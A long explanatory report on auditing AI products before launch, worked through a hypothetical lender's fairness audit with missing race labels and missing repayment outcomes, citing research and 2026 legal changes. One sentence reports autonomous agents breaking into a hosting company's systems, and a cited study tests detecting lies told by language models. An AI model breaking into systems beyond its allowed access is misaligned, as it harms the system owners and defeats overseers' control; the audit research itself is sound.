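# Auditing AI products with missing data and little time: what can and cannot be checked before launch

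## What an audit of an AI product is and what it needs

An audit of an AI product is a structured check against a stated standard, based on evidence that others could examine. Companies use AI products to screen loan applicants, rank job candidates and answer customers' questions, and an unfair or faulty pattern in one can affect many people before anyone notices it. The practice came to AI from older fields such as finance, aviation and medical devices, where firms keep records so that an examiner can trace how they made a decision. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) starts from the definition used by the IEEE, an engineering standards body, which describes an audit as an independent evaluation of whether software products and processes conform to regulations, standards, plans and procedures. The *Glossary of Terms* from the US National Telecommunications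 and Information Administration (NTIA) more loosely defines an audit as an evaluation of performance or process "against transparent criteria". Both definitions depend on criteria, because without them an examiner can describe a product but cannot conclude that it falls short.

### Audits, tests, benchmarks, red-teaming and impact assessments

People in the field often use these words interchangeably, though each activity supports a different kind of claim. In *Assessing AI*, a survey for the Center for Democracy & Technology, Bogen (2025) blames this habit for mismatched expectations.

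A software test shows whether a program does what its engineers specified. Raji and colleagues compare an AI system to a power plant, which can produce electricity reliably while polluting the river beside it. A loan model can return a score for every application, on time and without crashing, and still reject good applicants from one group. A benchmark score is a model's result on a fixed set of tasks. It helps in comparing models, but the tasks may differ greatly from what the product's users do, and the score comes with no pass mark.

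Red-teaming means attacking or provoking a system to bring out harmful behaviour. Bogen separates red-teaming for unforeseen harms, which needs a broad group of testers free to try what they choose, from red-teaming of a known safeguard, which may need specialists and a written protocol. A successful attack proves that a failure is possible but doesn't measure how often ordinary users will encounter it. An impact assessment is mostly a forecast of whom a product might affect and how badly, often written before there is anything to test.

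An audit can contain all of these. *Audit Cards* (2025), a proposal for how auditors should report their work, lists benchmarks, red-teaming and case studies among the methods auditors use. These methods become an audit when auditors check the product against a standard and keep a trail of evidence. An audit can therefore miss a harm that nobody wrote into the standard. Bogen describes inquiries that range from exploratory, such as interviews with the communities a product may affect, to specific, such as computing a single ratio, and warns against moving to specific ones too early.

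### Internal and external audits

An audit is internal when the organisation that builds or runs the system conducts it, and external when outsiders do. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), a survey of 152 people in and around the field, divides outsiders into contractors and independent investigators with no contract. The best-known investigations are independent. In 2016, for example, the news organisation ProPublica showed that a risk score used in US courts wrongly flagged Black defendants as likely reoffenders more often than white ones.

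Internal auditors have better access than external ones. In the survey, no internal auditor reported lacking data or technical access, while 58% of contractors and 50% of independent auditors did. Each group had only 11 to 16 people, but the difference is in the expected direction. External auditors' access can be narrow even when a company cooperates. After autonomous OpenAI agents recently broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, three researchers carried out the only external investigation. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) reports that the researchers had six days at OpenAI's offices and seven questions agreed in advance, and could not query the main model involved.

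Internal auditors lack independence. Raji and colleagues concede that such auditors have a stake in what they audit. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of the most advanced AI developers, describes pressure on companies' safety teams to narrow their scope or sign off early to keep a release on schedule.

Before a product launches, though, the choice of auditor is often limited. Outside investigators tend to arrive after release, when they can examine the public product. Some leading developers are exceptions, because the British and American government institutes for AI safety have tested their models before release and found problems that the developers then fixed. Most other teams will have an internal audit, a contractor's audit or none. Internal audit has also gained some regulatory backing. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*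 (2025) presents it as a way for developers to meet their duty to allocate responsibility for systemic risk under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

### Auditability

Auditability is how far a system, its records and its data allow an auditor to answer a given question about it, so it usually varies from one question to another. Many writers instead treat it as a property of the whole system. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*, define it as the capacity of an AI system, including the processes around it, to undergo systematic and independent evaluation against set standards. They rightly separate it from transparency (whether information is available) and explainability (whether people can understand the system).

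Two trial audits in *Pragmatic auditing* (Benbouzid, Plociennik and colleagues, 2024) show why. One examined a nearly finished tool that recommends settings for a safety component in machinery, and some of the data and models from its development were no longer accessible. The other examined the vision module of an early-stage robot meant to assist elderly people, for which the relevant data and models were not accessible yet. Even without the old training data, the auditors found that the tool's interface failed to convey how uncertain its suggestions were. They also found that the robot's team still had to demonstrate compliance with European data protection law. The paper's charts, which mark each stage of a project as audited or not, suggest that auditors could answer some questions but not others about the same system. This is a finer distinction than the paper's own conclusion that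 "not all systems can be audited".

A company may log every action of an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on its own, and still be unable to check whether the agent followed a rule that a human must approve payments. *Auditable Agents* (2026) explains that this can happen because the log has no field for approvals.

Goyal and colleagues tested this experimentally. They trained 1,650 small classifiers on synthetic data, each with a known gap between its average predictions for two groups, and then trained a second network to estimate that gap as an auditor would. They varied how many answers the auditor could collect (4 to 100), how much access it had to the classifier's internals, and how large the auditing network was. More answers and a larger network improved the estimate more than greater access did. When the task changed to detecting whether a developer had reported the model's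 real answer or its answer to some other input, access to the internals became decisive. On a third task, detecting lies told by four large language models, access to one internal layer gave most of the benefit. The classifiers had only five inputs, so the exact trade-offs may not carry over to a commercial model. Still, it makes little sense to call any of these systems auditable or not without saying what the auditor wants to find out.

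### From design to launch and after

Raji and colleagues, most of them then at Google, published the best-known framework for internal audits in January 2020. Its five stages all come before launch. The table shows them alongside a typical product's path to the launch review, the meeting or sign-off where the company decides whether to release the product.

| Point in the product's life | Audit stage | What the auditors do |
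|---|---|---|
| Idea and requirements | Scoping | Read the product requirements, confirm which principles apply, write an ethical review and a social impact assessment |
| Design | Mapping | Record who is responsible for what, interview engineers, begin a failure mode analysis (a list of the ways the product could go wrong) |
| Data and model building | Artifact collection | Gather the documents on the data and the model, and note which are missing |
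| Release candidate | Testing | Try hostile and unusual inputs, check results for different groups, rank risks by likelihood and severity |
| Launch review | Reflection | Compare results with the standard, agree on repairs with the engineers, write the report |
| Updates | No stage of its own | Repeat tests and amend the risk analysis |

The most important documents at the collection stage are datasheets and model cards. A datasheet describes how a team gathered a data set. A model card describes how a team built a model, what the model is for and how it performs for different groups. If these documents do not exist, the auditors may have to write them or make the product team do so.

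Raji and colleagues illustrated the framework with two invented projects at a consulting firm. One was a smile detector for photo booths, which the firm could approve after training it on more varied faces and making it opt-in for customers. The other was a tool to screen reports of child abuse, where a missed case could end in a child's death and a false alarm could separate a family. The audit of that tool might end with the project stalled or cancelled. There is little room for that outcome when an audit begins a week before the launch review instead of at scoping.

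The framework is dated in some respects. The paper that introduced it calls the process "necessarily boring, slow, meticulous and methodical" and acknowledges that fast, iterative development makes it harder to carry out. The framework also lets a company audit itself against principles it chose, and Benbouzid and colleagues doubt that this can show whether a system is really ethical. It covers the period after launch in the least detail. Developers now continually change general-purpose models and the software around them, and *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends giving each finding an expiry date, which is brought forward if the system changes in a way that matters. Benbouzid and colleagues would start a new audit when users' complaints accumulate or when the company takes the product into a new social setting.

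### What a finding requires

A hypothetical lender will replace its loan-screening model in six weeks and enter a new region at the same time. It has records of 40,000 past applicants, of whom it approved 24,000. Group B, a minority, makes up 2,000 of the applicants. The lender approved 1,000 of them, and 900 repaid. It approved 23,000 of the other 38,000 applicants, and 20,700 repaid. The lender never recorded race, so it knows the totals but not the figures for each group. Its product team has to find out, before the launch review, whether the new model will treat group B unfairly.

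An audit first needs a standard. Raji and colleagues expected engineers to respond to a reported gap between groups by asking how close to parity is close enough, and had no general answer. *AI System Evaluations*, from the US government's NTIA, reports that commenters were divided on whether independent audits are possible before people agree on criteria. A company can still set its own limit. It should do so before the test, as Bogen recommends, because a team that has already seen a gap of eight points will be tempted to accept it. The lender must also decide what should be equal. *Who Audits the Auditors?* reports the view of Reid Blackman, who runs an ethics consultancy, that no product can be fair by every measure at once, so someone has to make an ethical choice among them.

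The auditor then needs access to the system as it will run. For the lender, that means the new model together with its approval cut-off, its data feeds and any power loan officers have to overrule it. A test of last month's version with a different cut-off tests a different product, so Bogen asks auditors to state which version they examined.

An audit also needs records of the people affected. A comparison by race requires a group label, a record of which group each person belongs to, and the lender's file lacks labels for race. Even a file with labels can mislead. In *Access Denied*, Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025) simulated audits of two models, one predicting reoffending and one predicting health coverage, and found that common ways of trimming or anonymising personal records could make even a simple comparison of groups unreliable.

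The lender also needs records of outcomes, meaning what happened to people after the decision. It knows which of the 24,000 people it approved repaid, but not whether the 16,000 it rejected would have repaid. In the new region, it has no applicants.

The team also needs enough cases. Group B makes up 5% of the file, and the numbers shrink quickly if the team also looks at women in group B, or at applicants under 25. In an interview for *Who Audits the Auditors?*, the chief scientist of pymetrics, a company that screens job candidates, said sample size was a real problem for very small groups.

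Auditors have less time than the calendar suggests, because engineers also need time to fix what the audit finds. If the engineers need two weeks to repair and retest the model, a finding in week five comes too late to change what ships, unless the launch is delayed. *Assessing and Addressing Algorithmic Bias* (Garcia-Gathright, Springer and Cramer, 2018) reports that at the music service Spotify, measuring and correcting bias also had to compete with a planned roadmap of new features.

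Finally, someone must be able to act on the result, and many audits fail on this point. Of the 43 auditors who answered the question in *Who Audits the Auditors?*, 65% lacked a commitment from the company to fix problems within a set time, and 53% lacked the power to require changes before deployment. Four in five auditors had recommended changes that were never made. Before testing starts, the lender should therefore name a person who can delay the launch.

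These gaps affect an audit in different ways. If nobody can act on a finding, it is still true but changes nothing. If the group labels are missing, the team cannot directly compare applicants by race, but it can still check whether the new model predicts repayment among past borrowers as a whole.

### Comparing groups

Disaggregated evaluation means measuring a system's performance separately for each group, instead of only on average. Over 70% of the auditors in *Who Audits the Auditors?* measure accuracy for individual subgroups.

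The lender approved 60% of applicants, and 90% of those it approved repaid. The approval rate was 50% for group B and about 60.5% for everyone else, a gap of about 10.5 percentage points. The repayment rate among approved borrowers was 90% in both groups. These equal repayment rates don't show that the lender applied the same standard to everyone, because they cover only the people who got loans. The complaint to investigate is that the lender rejected applicants in group B who would have repaid.

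To examine that complaint, an auditor sorts applicants by what the lender decided and by what they would have done with a loan. The four resulting cells for group B are as follows.

| Group B | Would repay | Would not repay |
|---|---|---|
| Approved (1,000) | 900 | 100 |
| Rejected (1,000) | unknown | unknown |

The true positive rate is the share of people deserving a positive decision who get one. Here those are the people in the "would repay" column, so group B's rate is 900 divided by 900 plus the number of rejected applicants who would have repaid. To show the arithmetic with made-up numbers, suppose that 300 of the 1,000 rejected applicants in group B would have repaid, and 2,300 of the 15,000 rejected applicants outside it. The rate is then 900 out of 1,200, or 75%, for group B and 20,700 out of 23,000, or 90%, for everyone else. For the whole file it is 21,600 out of 24,200, or about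 89%, because group B is too small for its much lower rate to change the average much.

These figures describe the lender's past decisions. To audit the new model, the team would run it on the same 40,000 applications and fill in the cells again with its approvals and rejections. The team would then need only the missing group labels to compare approval rates. To compare true positive rates, it would also need to know whether people who never received a loan would have repaid one.

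## Checking for unequal treatment when group labels are missing

Companies and researchers have developed several substitutes for missing group labels, but most depend on an assumption that the company cannot confirm from its own data. An auditor can test these substitutes on the lender's past decisions, where the true gap in approval rates is 10.5 percentage points.

### Why companies lack group labels

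Holstein, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems*, interviewed 35 people from 25 product teams at 10 large companies, then surveyed 267 practitioners across the industry. Most published methods for measuring unfairness assumed that the auditor knew each person's group, but the interviewees often had group data only for a whole region or organisation, if at all. Of the survey respondents who answered the question, 70% said that tools for auditing without individual group labels would be very or extremely useful. The researchers recruited through personal contacts and sought out teams whose products had drawn bad press, so the participants probably cared more about fairness than most of their colleagues, and indifference is unlikely to explain their lack of data.

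In *What We Can't Measure, We Can't Understand*, Andrus, Spitzer and colleagues (2021) asked 38 people from 26 organisations, mostly US technology companies, what made it hard to check for unequal treatment. Almost all described access to demographic data as a significant barrier. Nearly every company that gathered its own data had users' age and gender, but few had their race, except in hiring, healthcare and parts of finance. Most teams without data on race did not try to check for racial bias.

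Privacy law was one reason companies lacked group labels. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives extra protection to "special categories" of data, which include race and health but not age or gender. Few interviewees thought the GDPR banned collecting such data entirely, but many companies, including some in the US, avoided it anyway. Requests for new data often stalled when legal and privacy teams asked whether the company needed it.

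Companies also feared what they might find. If a company measures a racial gap and has no plan to close it, the measurement can become evidence in a lawsuit. One interviewee described lawyers weighing the benefits of testing against the risk that the results would leak or come up in litigation. Others worried that asking about race would make a company look worse if people already distrusted it with their data. When a social media team asked users whether they would share more about themselves, most said no, and some wondered what the platform would then stop showing them.

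More recent sources suggest that little has changed, although changes in the law are more visible. In *Navigating Demographic Measurement for Fairness and Equity*, Bogen (2024) writes that a large proportion of public and private organisations still struggle to measure bias because demographic data is missing or incomplete. Zaccour and colleagues similarly write that research often assumes access to sensitive data that real audits lack. These are specialists' general assessments, not repeats of the earlier surveys, so they cannot rule out a modest improvement.

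### The law in December 2026

The EU's AI Act originally let providers of high-risk AI systems, which include systems for scoring individuals' credit, use special categories of data to detect and correct bias. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) moved this permission from Article 10(5) to a new Article 4a and extended it to deployers, the organisations that use high-risk systems, and to providers and deployers of all other AI systems and models. The permission does not oblige anyone to look for bias. The EU's data protection bodies had urged in January that such processing remain strictly necessary, as the National Law Review reported, and the final text keeps that test. The amendment entered into force three days after its publication on 24 July, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas.

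Article 4a sets six conditions. The company must be unable to do the job with other data, including synthetic or anonymised data. It must limit re-use of the sensitive data and protect it with measures such as pseudonymisation. It must control and document who has access, and it must not share the data with other parties. It must delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. It must also record why it needed the data.

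Zaccour and colleagues found in simulations that anonymised records can give unreliable comparisons between groups, which helps a company argue that it meets the first condition. The conditions on sharing and deletion make auditing harder, because an outside auditor may be unable to see the labels and a later examiner cannot recompute a result from deleted data. A company that relies on Article 4a should therefore keep the counts for each group, the code that produced them and a record of how it obtained the labels.

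Interviewees from finance told Andrus and colleagues that US law requires mortgage lenders to collect applicants' race and nearly bars other lenders from doing so. Other lenders can still ask in optional surveys. If the hypothetical lender offers personal loans in the US, federal policy is part of the reason its labels are missing.

The main federal rule is Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) amended it in April 2026. According to the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*, the agency removed the "effects test" and stated that the Act does not recognise disparate-impact liability. Such liability can arise when a neutral policy harms one group more than others, even if nobody intended it. The agency also narrowed the ban on discouraging applicants and restricted credit programmes aimed at disadvantaged groups. The Government Accountability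 Office's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026) gives the effective date as 21 July.

These amendments do not change whether a lender may ask about race, but a lender now has less legal reason to look for unintended gaps and faces less legal risk under this Act if it finds one. On 29 October the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued to overturn the amendments, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), an announcement from the National Consumer Law Center, which represents them. Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* reports that it is the second such suit. The CFPB has also revised its data-collection rule for small-business lending, but lenders need not comply until January 2028.

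### What the totals can show

Without any labels, the lender can still calculate bounds, the lowest and highest values of a quantity that are consistent with its data. Suppose it has a reliable estimate that 2,000 of its 40,000 applicants belong to group B. It approved 24,000 people and rejected 16,000. Both numbers exceed 2,000, so the lender may have approved anywhere from none to all of the applicants in group B.

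Group B's approval rate could therefore be anything from 0 to 100%. If it were 0%, the rate for everyone else would be 24,000 out of 38,000, or 63%. If it were 100%, the rate for everyone else would be 22,000 out of 38,000, or 58%. The gap could be as large as 63 points against group B or 42 points in its favour. In general, the number of approvals in a group cannot exceed the group's size or the total number of approvals, or be less than the group's size minus the total number of rejections. For a small minority, these limits rule out almost no approval rates, so the lender needs more data.

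### Asking a sample of applicants

The most direct remedy is to ask people which groups they belong to. This avoids guessing, but the records still need careful interpretation. For example, a product manager at a social media company told Andrus and colleagues that "unknown" gender in its records covered both users who had declined to answer and those who had never provided an answer.

The larger difficulty is that approved and rejected applicants may reply at different rates. Suppose the lender writes to all 40,000 applicants and gets answers from 10% of those it approved and 4% of those it rejected. It would hear from 100 approved and 40 rejected members of group B, and from 2,300 approved and 600 rejected applicants outside it. Among those who replied, the approval rate would be 71% for group B and 79% for everyone else, a gap of 8 points, while the gap among all applicants is 10.5 points.

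The lender can correct this error because it knows its decision on every application. Members of group B sent 100 of the 2,400 replies from approved applicants and 40 of the 640 from rejected ones. Applying those shares to all 24,000 approvals and 16,000 rejections gives 1,000 approved and 1,000 rejected members of group B, which are the true numbers.

The correction works only if members of group B are as likely to reply as other people who received the same decision. If rejected members of group B answer half as often, the lender hears from 20 of them instead of 40. It estimates that it rejected only about 516 people in group B, which puts the group's approval rate at 66%, compared with 60% for everyone else. The 20 missing replies turn a gap of 10.5 points against group B into one of 6 points in its favour. Nothing in the lender's file would reveal the mistake. With so few replies from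 group B, chance alone could also change the result considerably.

Explaining why the question is asked may help. Healthcare interviewees in the same study saw collecting such data as a kind of donation, like giving blood. A participant from finance, where response rates to optional surveys were extremely low, said that collecting the data more reliably could increase the institution's liability. That institution used the few answers it received only to check data it had inferred by other means.

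### Inferring race from surname and address

A proxy is recorded information that stands in for information that wasn't recorded. US financial institutions commonly use surname and address as proxies for race, through a method called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) has also used BISG.

Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG) starts with census data on the share of people with a given surname who belong to each group. It then adjusts that share for the applicant's neighbourhood, using data on where each group lives. The formula is P(group | surname, area) ∝ P(group | surname) × P(area | group). Suppose 40% of people with an applicant's surname belong to group B, and members of group B are four times as likely as other people to live in the applicant's area. The weights are 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 for group B and 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for everyone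 else, so the probability that the applicant belongs to group B is 1.6 / 2.2, or about 73%. The calculation assumes that surname and address are unrelated within each group.

The simplest way to use these probabilities is to set a threshold and label everyone above it as a member of group B. Suppose the lender's threshold correctly labels 60% of group B and wrongly labels 3% of everyone else. The labelled group then contains 1,200 people who belong to group B and 1,140 who do not. Almost half of the labels are wrong despite the 3% error rate, because group B is much smaller than the rest of the population.

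If the errors are unrelated to approval within each group, the lender approved 600 of the 1,200 and 690 of the 1,140, for a total of 1,290 out of 2,340, or 55.1%. Among the 37,660 people without the label, it approved 22,710, or 60.3%. The estimated gap is 5.2 points, about half the true one.

A lender that knows the proxy's error rates can correct for this shrinkage. Group B makes up 51% of the people with the label and 2% of those without it, so the estimated gap is 49% of the true gap. Dividing 5.2 by 0.49 gives roughly 10.5 again.

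The proxy's errors are often related to whether an applicant is approved. An address-based proxy works best for people who live in segregated neighbourhoods, and they may have lower incomes than other members of their group. The table shows three versions of the lender's file, each with a true gap of 10.5 points and a proxy that labels 60% of group B and 3% of everyone else as group B.

| Members of group B whom the proxy tends to find | Approved among the 1,200 correctly labelled | Approved among the 1,140 wrongly labelled | Estimated gap |
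|---|---|---|---|
| A typical cross-section | 600 | 690 | 5.2 points |
| People in poorer neighbourhoods | 480 | 570 | 16.1 points |
| Better-off people | 720 | 690 | −0.3 points |

If the proxy mostly identifies people in poorer neighbourhoods, it exaggerates the gap, and dividing by 0.49 would exaggerate it further, to 33 points. If it mostly identifies better-off people, the measured gap disappears. The overall error rates are the same in all three versions, so the lender cannot use them to tell which one it has.

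Chen, Kallus and colleagues (2019) analysed these errors mathematically in *Fairness Under Unawareness* and tested the results on public US mortgage applications, which include applicants' race. When they used location as the proxy for race, thresholds generally exaggerated the disparity, and the size of the error depended heavily on the threshold. A company could therefore change its audit result considerably by changing the threshold, which looks like a technical detail.

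The same paper proposes counting people in fractions instead. An applicant with a 73% probability of belonging to group B counts as 0.73 of a member, and the rest of that person counts towards everyone else. The resulting error in group B's approval rate has a simple form:

estimated rate − true rate = −(average covariance between approval and membership of group B, among people with the same proxy values) ÷ (group B's share of applicants)

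The covariance is zero if members of group B are approved as often as other people with the same surname and neighbourhood. If they are approved less often, the covariance is negative, and the method overstates their approval rate and understates the gap. The error tended in that direction in the mortgage data. This is a problem for a discrimination audit because the method misses differences between groups that remain among people with the same surname and neighbourhood.

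A small survey can reveal some of these problems. In the version where the proxy mostly identifies people in poorer neighbourhoods, it identifies 72% of the rejected members of group B but only 48% of the approved ones. A lender can look for this difference and correct for it by asking a sample of rejected and approved applicants about their race, if the people who reply are typical.

Not every company has time for such checks. A data scientist in automated hiring told Holstein and colleagues that their team had built a tool to estimate sex and ethnicity from names and internet addresses, but found it buggy and decided not to use it. Other interviewees feared that proxies would add biases of their own, which teams would then also have to check for.

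### Linking to outside data

Another organisation may already hold the missing labels. If some of the lender's applicants also have mortgages elsewhere, for example, the mortgage lender may have recorded their race. Matching the two files would give accurate labels for those applicants, and Bogen's guide describes cryptographic methods that let two organisations compute a joint result without showing each other their records. The matched applicants may still be atypical, because homeowners may be approved more often than other people.

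Data about places is easier to get than data about individuals, and it can narrow the bounds. Suppose 1,000 applicants live in a district where group B makes up 90% of applicants, and the lender approved 480 of them. At most 100 of those approvals went to people outside group B, so between 380 and 480 went to the 900 members of group B. The other 39,000 applicants include 1,100 members of group B, and the lender may have approved any number of those 1,100, from none to all.

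Group B's total approvals are therefore between 380 and 1,580, a rate of 19% to 79%. The gap is between 43 points against group B and 20 points in its favour. This range is much narrower than before, but it still includes zero. Almost all the improvement comes from the one segregated district, and the data contains little information about members of group B who live elsewhere.

Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2022) developed this approach in general form in *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination*. They showed that when decisions and race are in separate files linked only by proxies, many different gaps between groups usually fit the data equally well. Their method finds the narrowest range that contains all of these gaps. The range shrinks when the proxies nearly determine a person's group, or when almost everyone with the same proxy values received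 the same decision.

Counting people in fractions gives a single figure within this range. For the lender, it assigns group B 90% of the 480 approvals in the district and 2.8% of the 23,520 approvals elsewhere, about 1,095 in total, which gives an estimated gap of 5.5 points. This estimate is more precise than the range from −20 to 43 only because it assumes that the groups have equal approval rates within each area.

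A weaker assumption may be easier to defend. If the lender has good reason to think it did not approve group B more often than other people in the same area, the gap is between 5.5 and 43 points. An auditor should report the range both with and without this assumption, because some readers may reject it.

Both calculations also need figures for each area that describe the people being audited for, and the people who apply for loans in a district may differ from the people who live there. Holstein and colleagues heard of a similar problem from a company that made tutoring software. The company could learn the demographics of a whole school, but sometimes only the gifted or remedial pupils used the product, and the company might have no way to check whether this was happening.

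### Looking for bias without labelling people

Some audits look for suspicious errors without determining who belongs to which group. *A Keyword Based Approach to Understanding the Overpenalization of Marginalized Groups* (Yee, Schoenauer Sebag and colleagues, 2022) describes such an audit at Twitter. The company used a model to score English-language posts for "marginal abuse", meaning unpleasant content that did not break the rules. It did not recommend high-scoring posts to people who did not follow the author. Earlier research had found that such models often wrongly flag posts by or about minorities.

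The researchers started with posts that had each been judged by five human reviewers. They trained a simple second model to predict, from a post's words, whether the abuse model had wrongly flagged it. This second model used 6,313 words, and the researchers read the 350 that most strongly predicted a false alarm. These included identity terms such as "gay", "muslim" and "deaf", slurs that the targeted groups have reclaimed, and words such as "racist" that people use when objecting to abuse. A team that started with its own list of sensitive words might have missed some of these.

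Next, they measured the problem for each keyword by comparing harmless posts containing the word with abusive posts that did not contain it, and calculating how often the model gave the abusive post the higher score. A low figure means that the word itself makes harmless posts look abusive. To reduce the problem, they retrained the model with about 46,000 extra posts containing the keywords. The gap between the best and worst keywords on this measure fell from 0.317 to 0.264, with only a slight loss in overall accuracy. The extra data helped with only some keywords, and the researchers could not find out why.

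This audit could not show that the model treated Black or gay authors worse than others, because it examined words, not the people who wrote them. It also treated the reviewers' judgements as correct, although reviewers can be biased too. Yee and colleagues add that their method finds common problems most easily and may overlook serious harm to small communities. The audit still found a specific fault that engineers could work on, without anyone recording or guessing a user's identity.

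The lender could adapt the idea using the 21,600 people who repaid, out of the 24,000 it approved in the past. It can run the new model on their applications, pick out the ones the model would reject, and look for what those applicants have in common, such as short tenancies or irregular pay. If one kind of applicant accounts for many of these mistaken rejections, the team has a fault to fix, even if it never learns whether group B was affected most.

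A lender can also change one detail of an application and leave the rest alone. Bogen suggests probing résumé-screening systems with fictional names common in different communities, and the lender can do the same with an applicant's surname or postcode. If the decision changes, the model is responding to that detail. Even if it doesn't change, the model may still disadvantage group B through income, employment history or anything else that differs between the groups.

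Measures of inequality need even less information. The Gini coefficient, which economists use to describe income inequality, is the average difference in amount across all pairs of people, divided by twice the average amount. It is 0 when everyone receives the same amount and approaches 1 when one person receives everything. *Measuring Disparate Outcomes of Content Recommendation Algorithms with Distributional Inequality Metrics* (Lazovich, Belli and colleagues, 2022) applied such measures to Twitter's timeline to see which algorithms contributed most to the uneven attention that authors received.

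The Gini coefficient is almost useless for loan approvals. If an approval counts as 1 and a rejection as 0, the lender's coefficient is 0.40, the share of applicants it rejected. With the same number of rejections, it would still be 0.40 if the lender had rejected everyone in group B or no one in it, because the coefficient depends only on how much people receive, not on who they are. The lender could use it to check whether the new model concentrates credit among fewer borrowers, for example by giving some people much larger loans, but not whether the model treats one race worse than another.

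### Whether inferring race is itself a harm

Some people object to racial inference even when the purpose is to find discrimination. An interviewee from the hiring industry told Andrus and colleagues that the company would be "deeply opposed" to it. Another, from social media, rejected inferring race or sexual orientation without users' fully informed consent. Guessing someone's race from their name denies them a say in how they are classified, and the guess may be wrong. Yee and colleagues describe scholars' worry that such methods treat race and gender as fixed natural facts when they are partly social conventions. Bogen warns that carelessly gathered demographic data can increase surveillance of communities that already suffer from it and can contribute to human rights abuses.

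The main reply is that not measuring also harms people. If the lender never estimates the gap, the applicants in group B whom it wrongly rejects stay rejected, and they cannot discover the pattern themselves. Bogen's guide quotes the view that "ignoring that kind of data is also not an option", and adds that missing data does not justify careless collection. In some cases, inferring race can even be more suitable than asking applicants to report it. If loan officers discriminate based on what a surname suggests, the race they perceive may matter more than the race the applicant would report.

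The lender needs only totals to estimate a gap, so it can calculate the probabilities of each applicant's race, add them up and delete them without attaching a race to anyone's record. Some of the people Andrus and colleagues interviewed thought that estimates for whole groups might ease the concerns about consent and dignity. In finance, a separate compliance team often does the testing, so the engineers who build a model never see anyone's inferred race. This protects applicants, but it can leave the engineers unaware of how their model treats different groups.

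These precautions answer much of the objection to a one-off estimate of racial gaps in lending, where the method is well established and a wrongful rejection seriously harms applicants. They are less convincing for traits such as sexual orientation, because names and addresses barely indicate it and leaked data could put people in danger. They also do little to justify inference when nobody intends to act on the result, because applicants then bear the risk and gain nothing. The lender should therefore decide how large a gap would delay the launch before it infers anyone's race, and it should first consider asking applicants directly.

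## Missing outcomes and products that have no users yet

Even if the lender knew every applicant's race, it could not tell how many people in group B it had wrongly turned away, because it has no repayment records for the people it rejected. Researchers call this problem selective labels, meaning that a company knows an outcome only for people who received a certain decision. Outcomes can also be missing because they have not happened yet, because the company recorded something else in their place, or because nobody has used the product. An audit team needs to know which problem it has, because waiting a year would supply a late outcome but would never show whether a rejected applicant would have repaid.

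### Outcomes known only for some people

*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) named the problem and illustrated it with bail. A court learns whether a defendant fails to return for trial only if the judge releases that defendant. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes the same difficulty at a company that made very small loans. When a model would have refused a loan that the loan officers had made, the company could check the model's decision against its records of what happened. It had no such records for applicants the model would have approved but the officers had turned down.

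Suppose the hypothetical lender has reliable group labels. Of the 2,000 applicants in group B, 900 received loans and repaid them, 100 defaulted, and 1,000 received no loan, so whether they would have repaid is unknown. The share of the group that would repay a loan is 45% if none of those 1,000 would have repaid and 95% if all of them would have. For the other 38,000 applicants, the range is 54.5% to 93.9%. The true positive rate of the lender's past decisions could be anywhere from 47% to 100% for group B and from 58% to 100% for everyone else, so the records are consistent with severe unfairness to either group.

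More records of the same kind would not narrow group B's range. With 4 million past applications in the same proportions, it would still run from 45% to 95%. Mansouri (2026) makes the general point in *Hidden Tails* that the range comes from how the company collected its data, and a larger sample only locates the two ends of the range more precisely.

The gap in the records also affects the comparison between the new model and the old decisions. Suppose the team runs the new model on group B's old applications. The model approves 800 of the 1,000 past borrowers, of whom 740 repaid, and 300 of the 1,000 people the lender rejected. Among past borrowers, it makes 220 mistakes by approving 60 people who defaulted and rejecting 160 who repaid. The lender made 100 mistakes among the same borrowers. The 700 applicants whom both would reject don't affect the comparison, so the result depends on how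 many of the 300 newly approved applicants would repay. If all 300 would repay, the new model makes 180 fewer mistakes than the lender did. If none would, it makes 420 more. The two are equal if 210 of them, or 70%, would repay. Drawing on work by Ben-Michael and colleagues, D'Amour explains that, in general, the width of this range is proportional to the share of people whom human reviewers refused and the model would accept.

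Many teams avoid the problem by measuring accuracy only among approved people. Mansouri shows that this can mislead, using 2012 data from LendingClub, a US online lender. Of 390,644 applications, only 53,367 had led to loans with a known result. Mansouri compared three models by the average size of their worst 5% of errors. The model that looked best on the issued loans came out worst across all applicants. This second ranking is an estimate, because 180,903 of the applicants had credit scores below the lender's minimum and nobody in that range had received a loan.

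The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to reach appropriate, documented levels of accuracy. In *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026) argue that a company could meet that duty with figures that leave out the people who matter most. They also show that an auditor can sometimes prove, whatever the missing outcomes turn out to be, that another model would make fewer mistakes for both groups with no larger gap in approval rates.

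### What would narrow the range

The lender could look for more evidence about the people it rejected. The table gives invented findings for group B and the range each would leave.

| Further evidence | What the lender finds | Share of group B who would repay |
|---|---|---|
| None | No record for the 1,000 rejected applicants | 45% to 95% |
| Lenient and strict loan officers | Lenient officers approved 600 of the 1,000 applicants they saw, and 520 repaid | 52% to 92% |
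| Credit records from other lenders | 400 of the rejected applicants borrowed elsewhere, and 200 repaid | 55% to 85% |
| Loans to 100 rejected applicants chosen at random | 30 repay | about 55.5% to 64.5%, allowing for chance |

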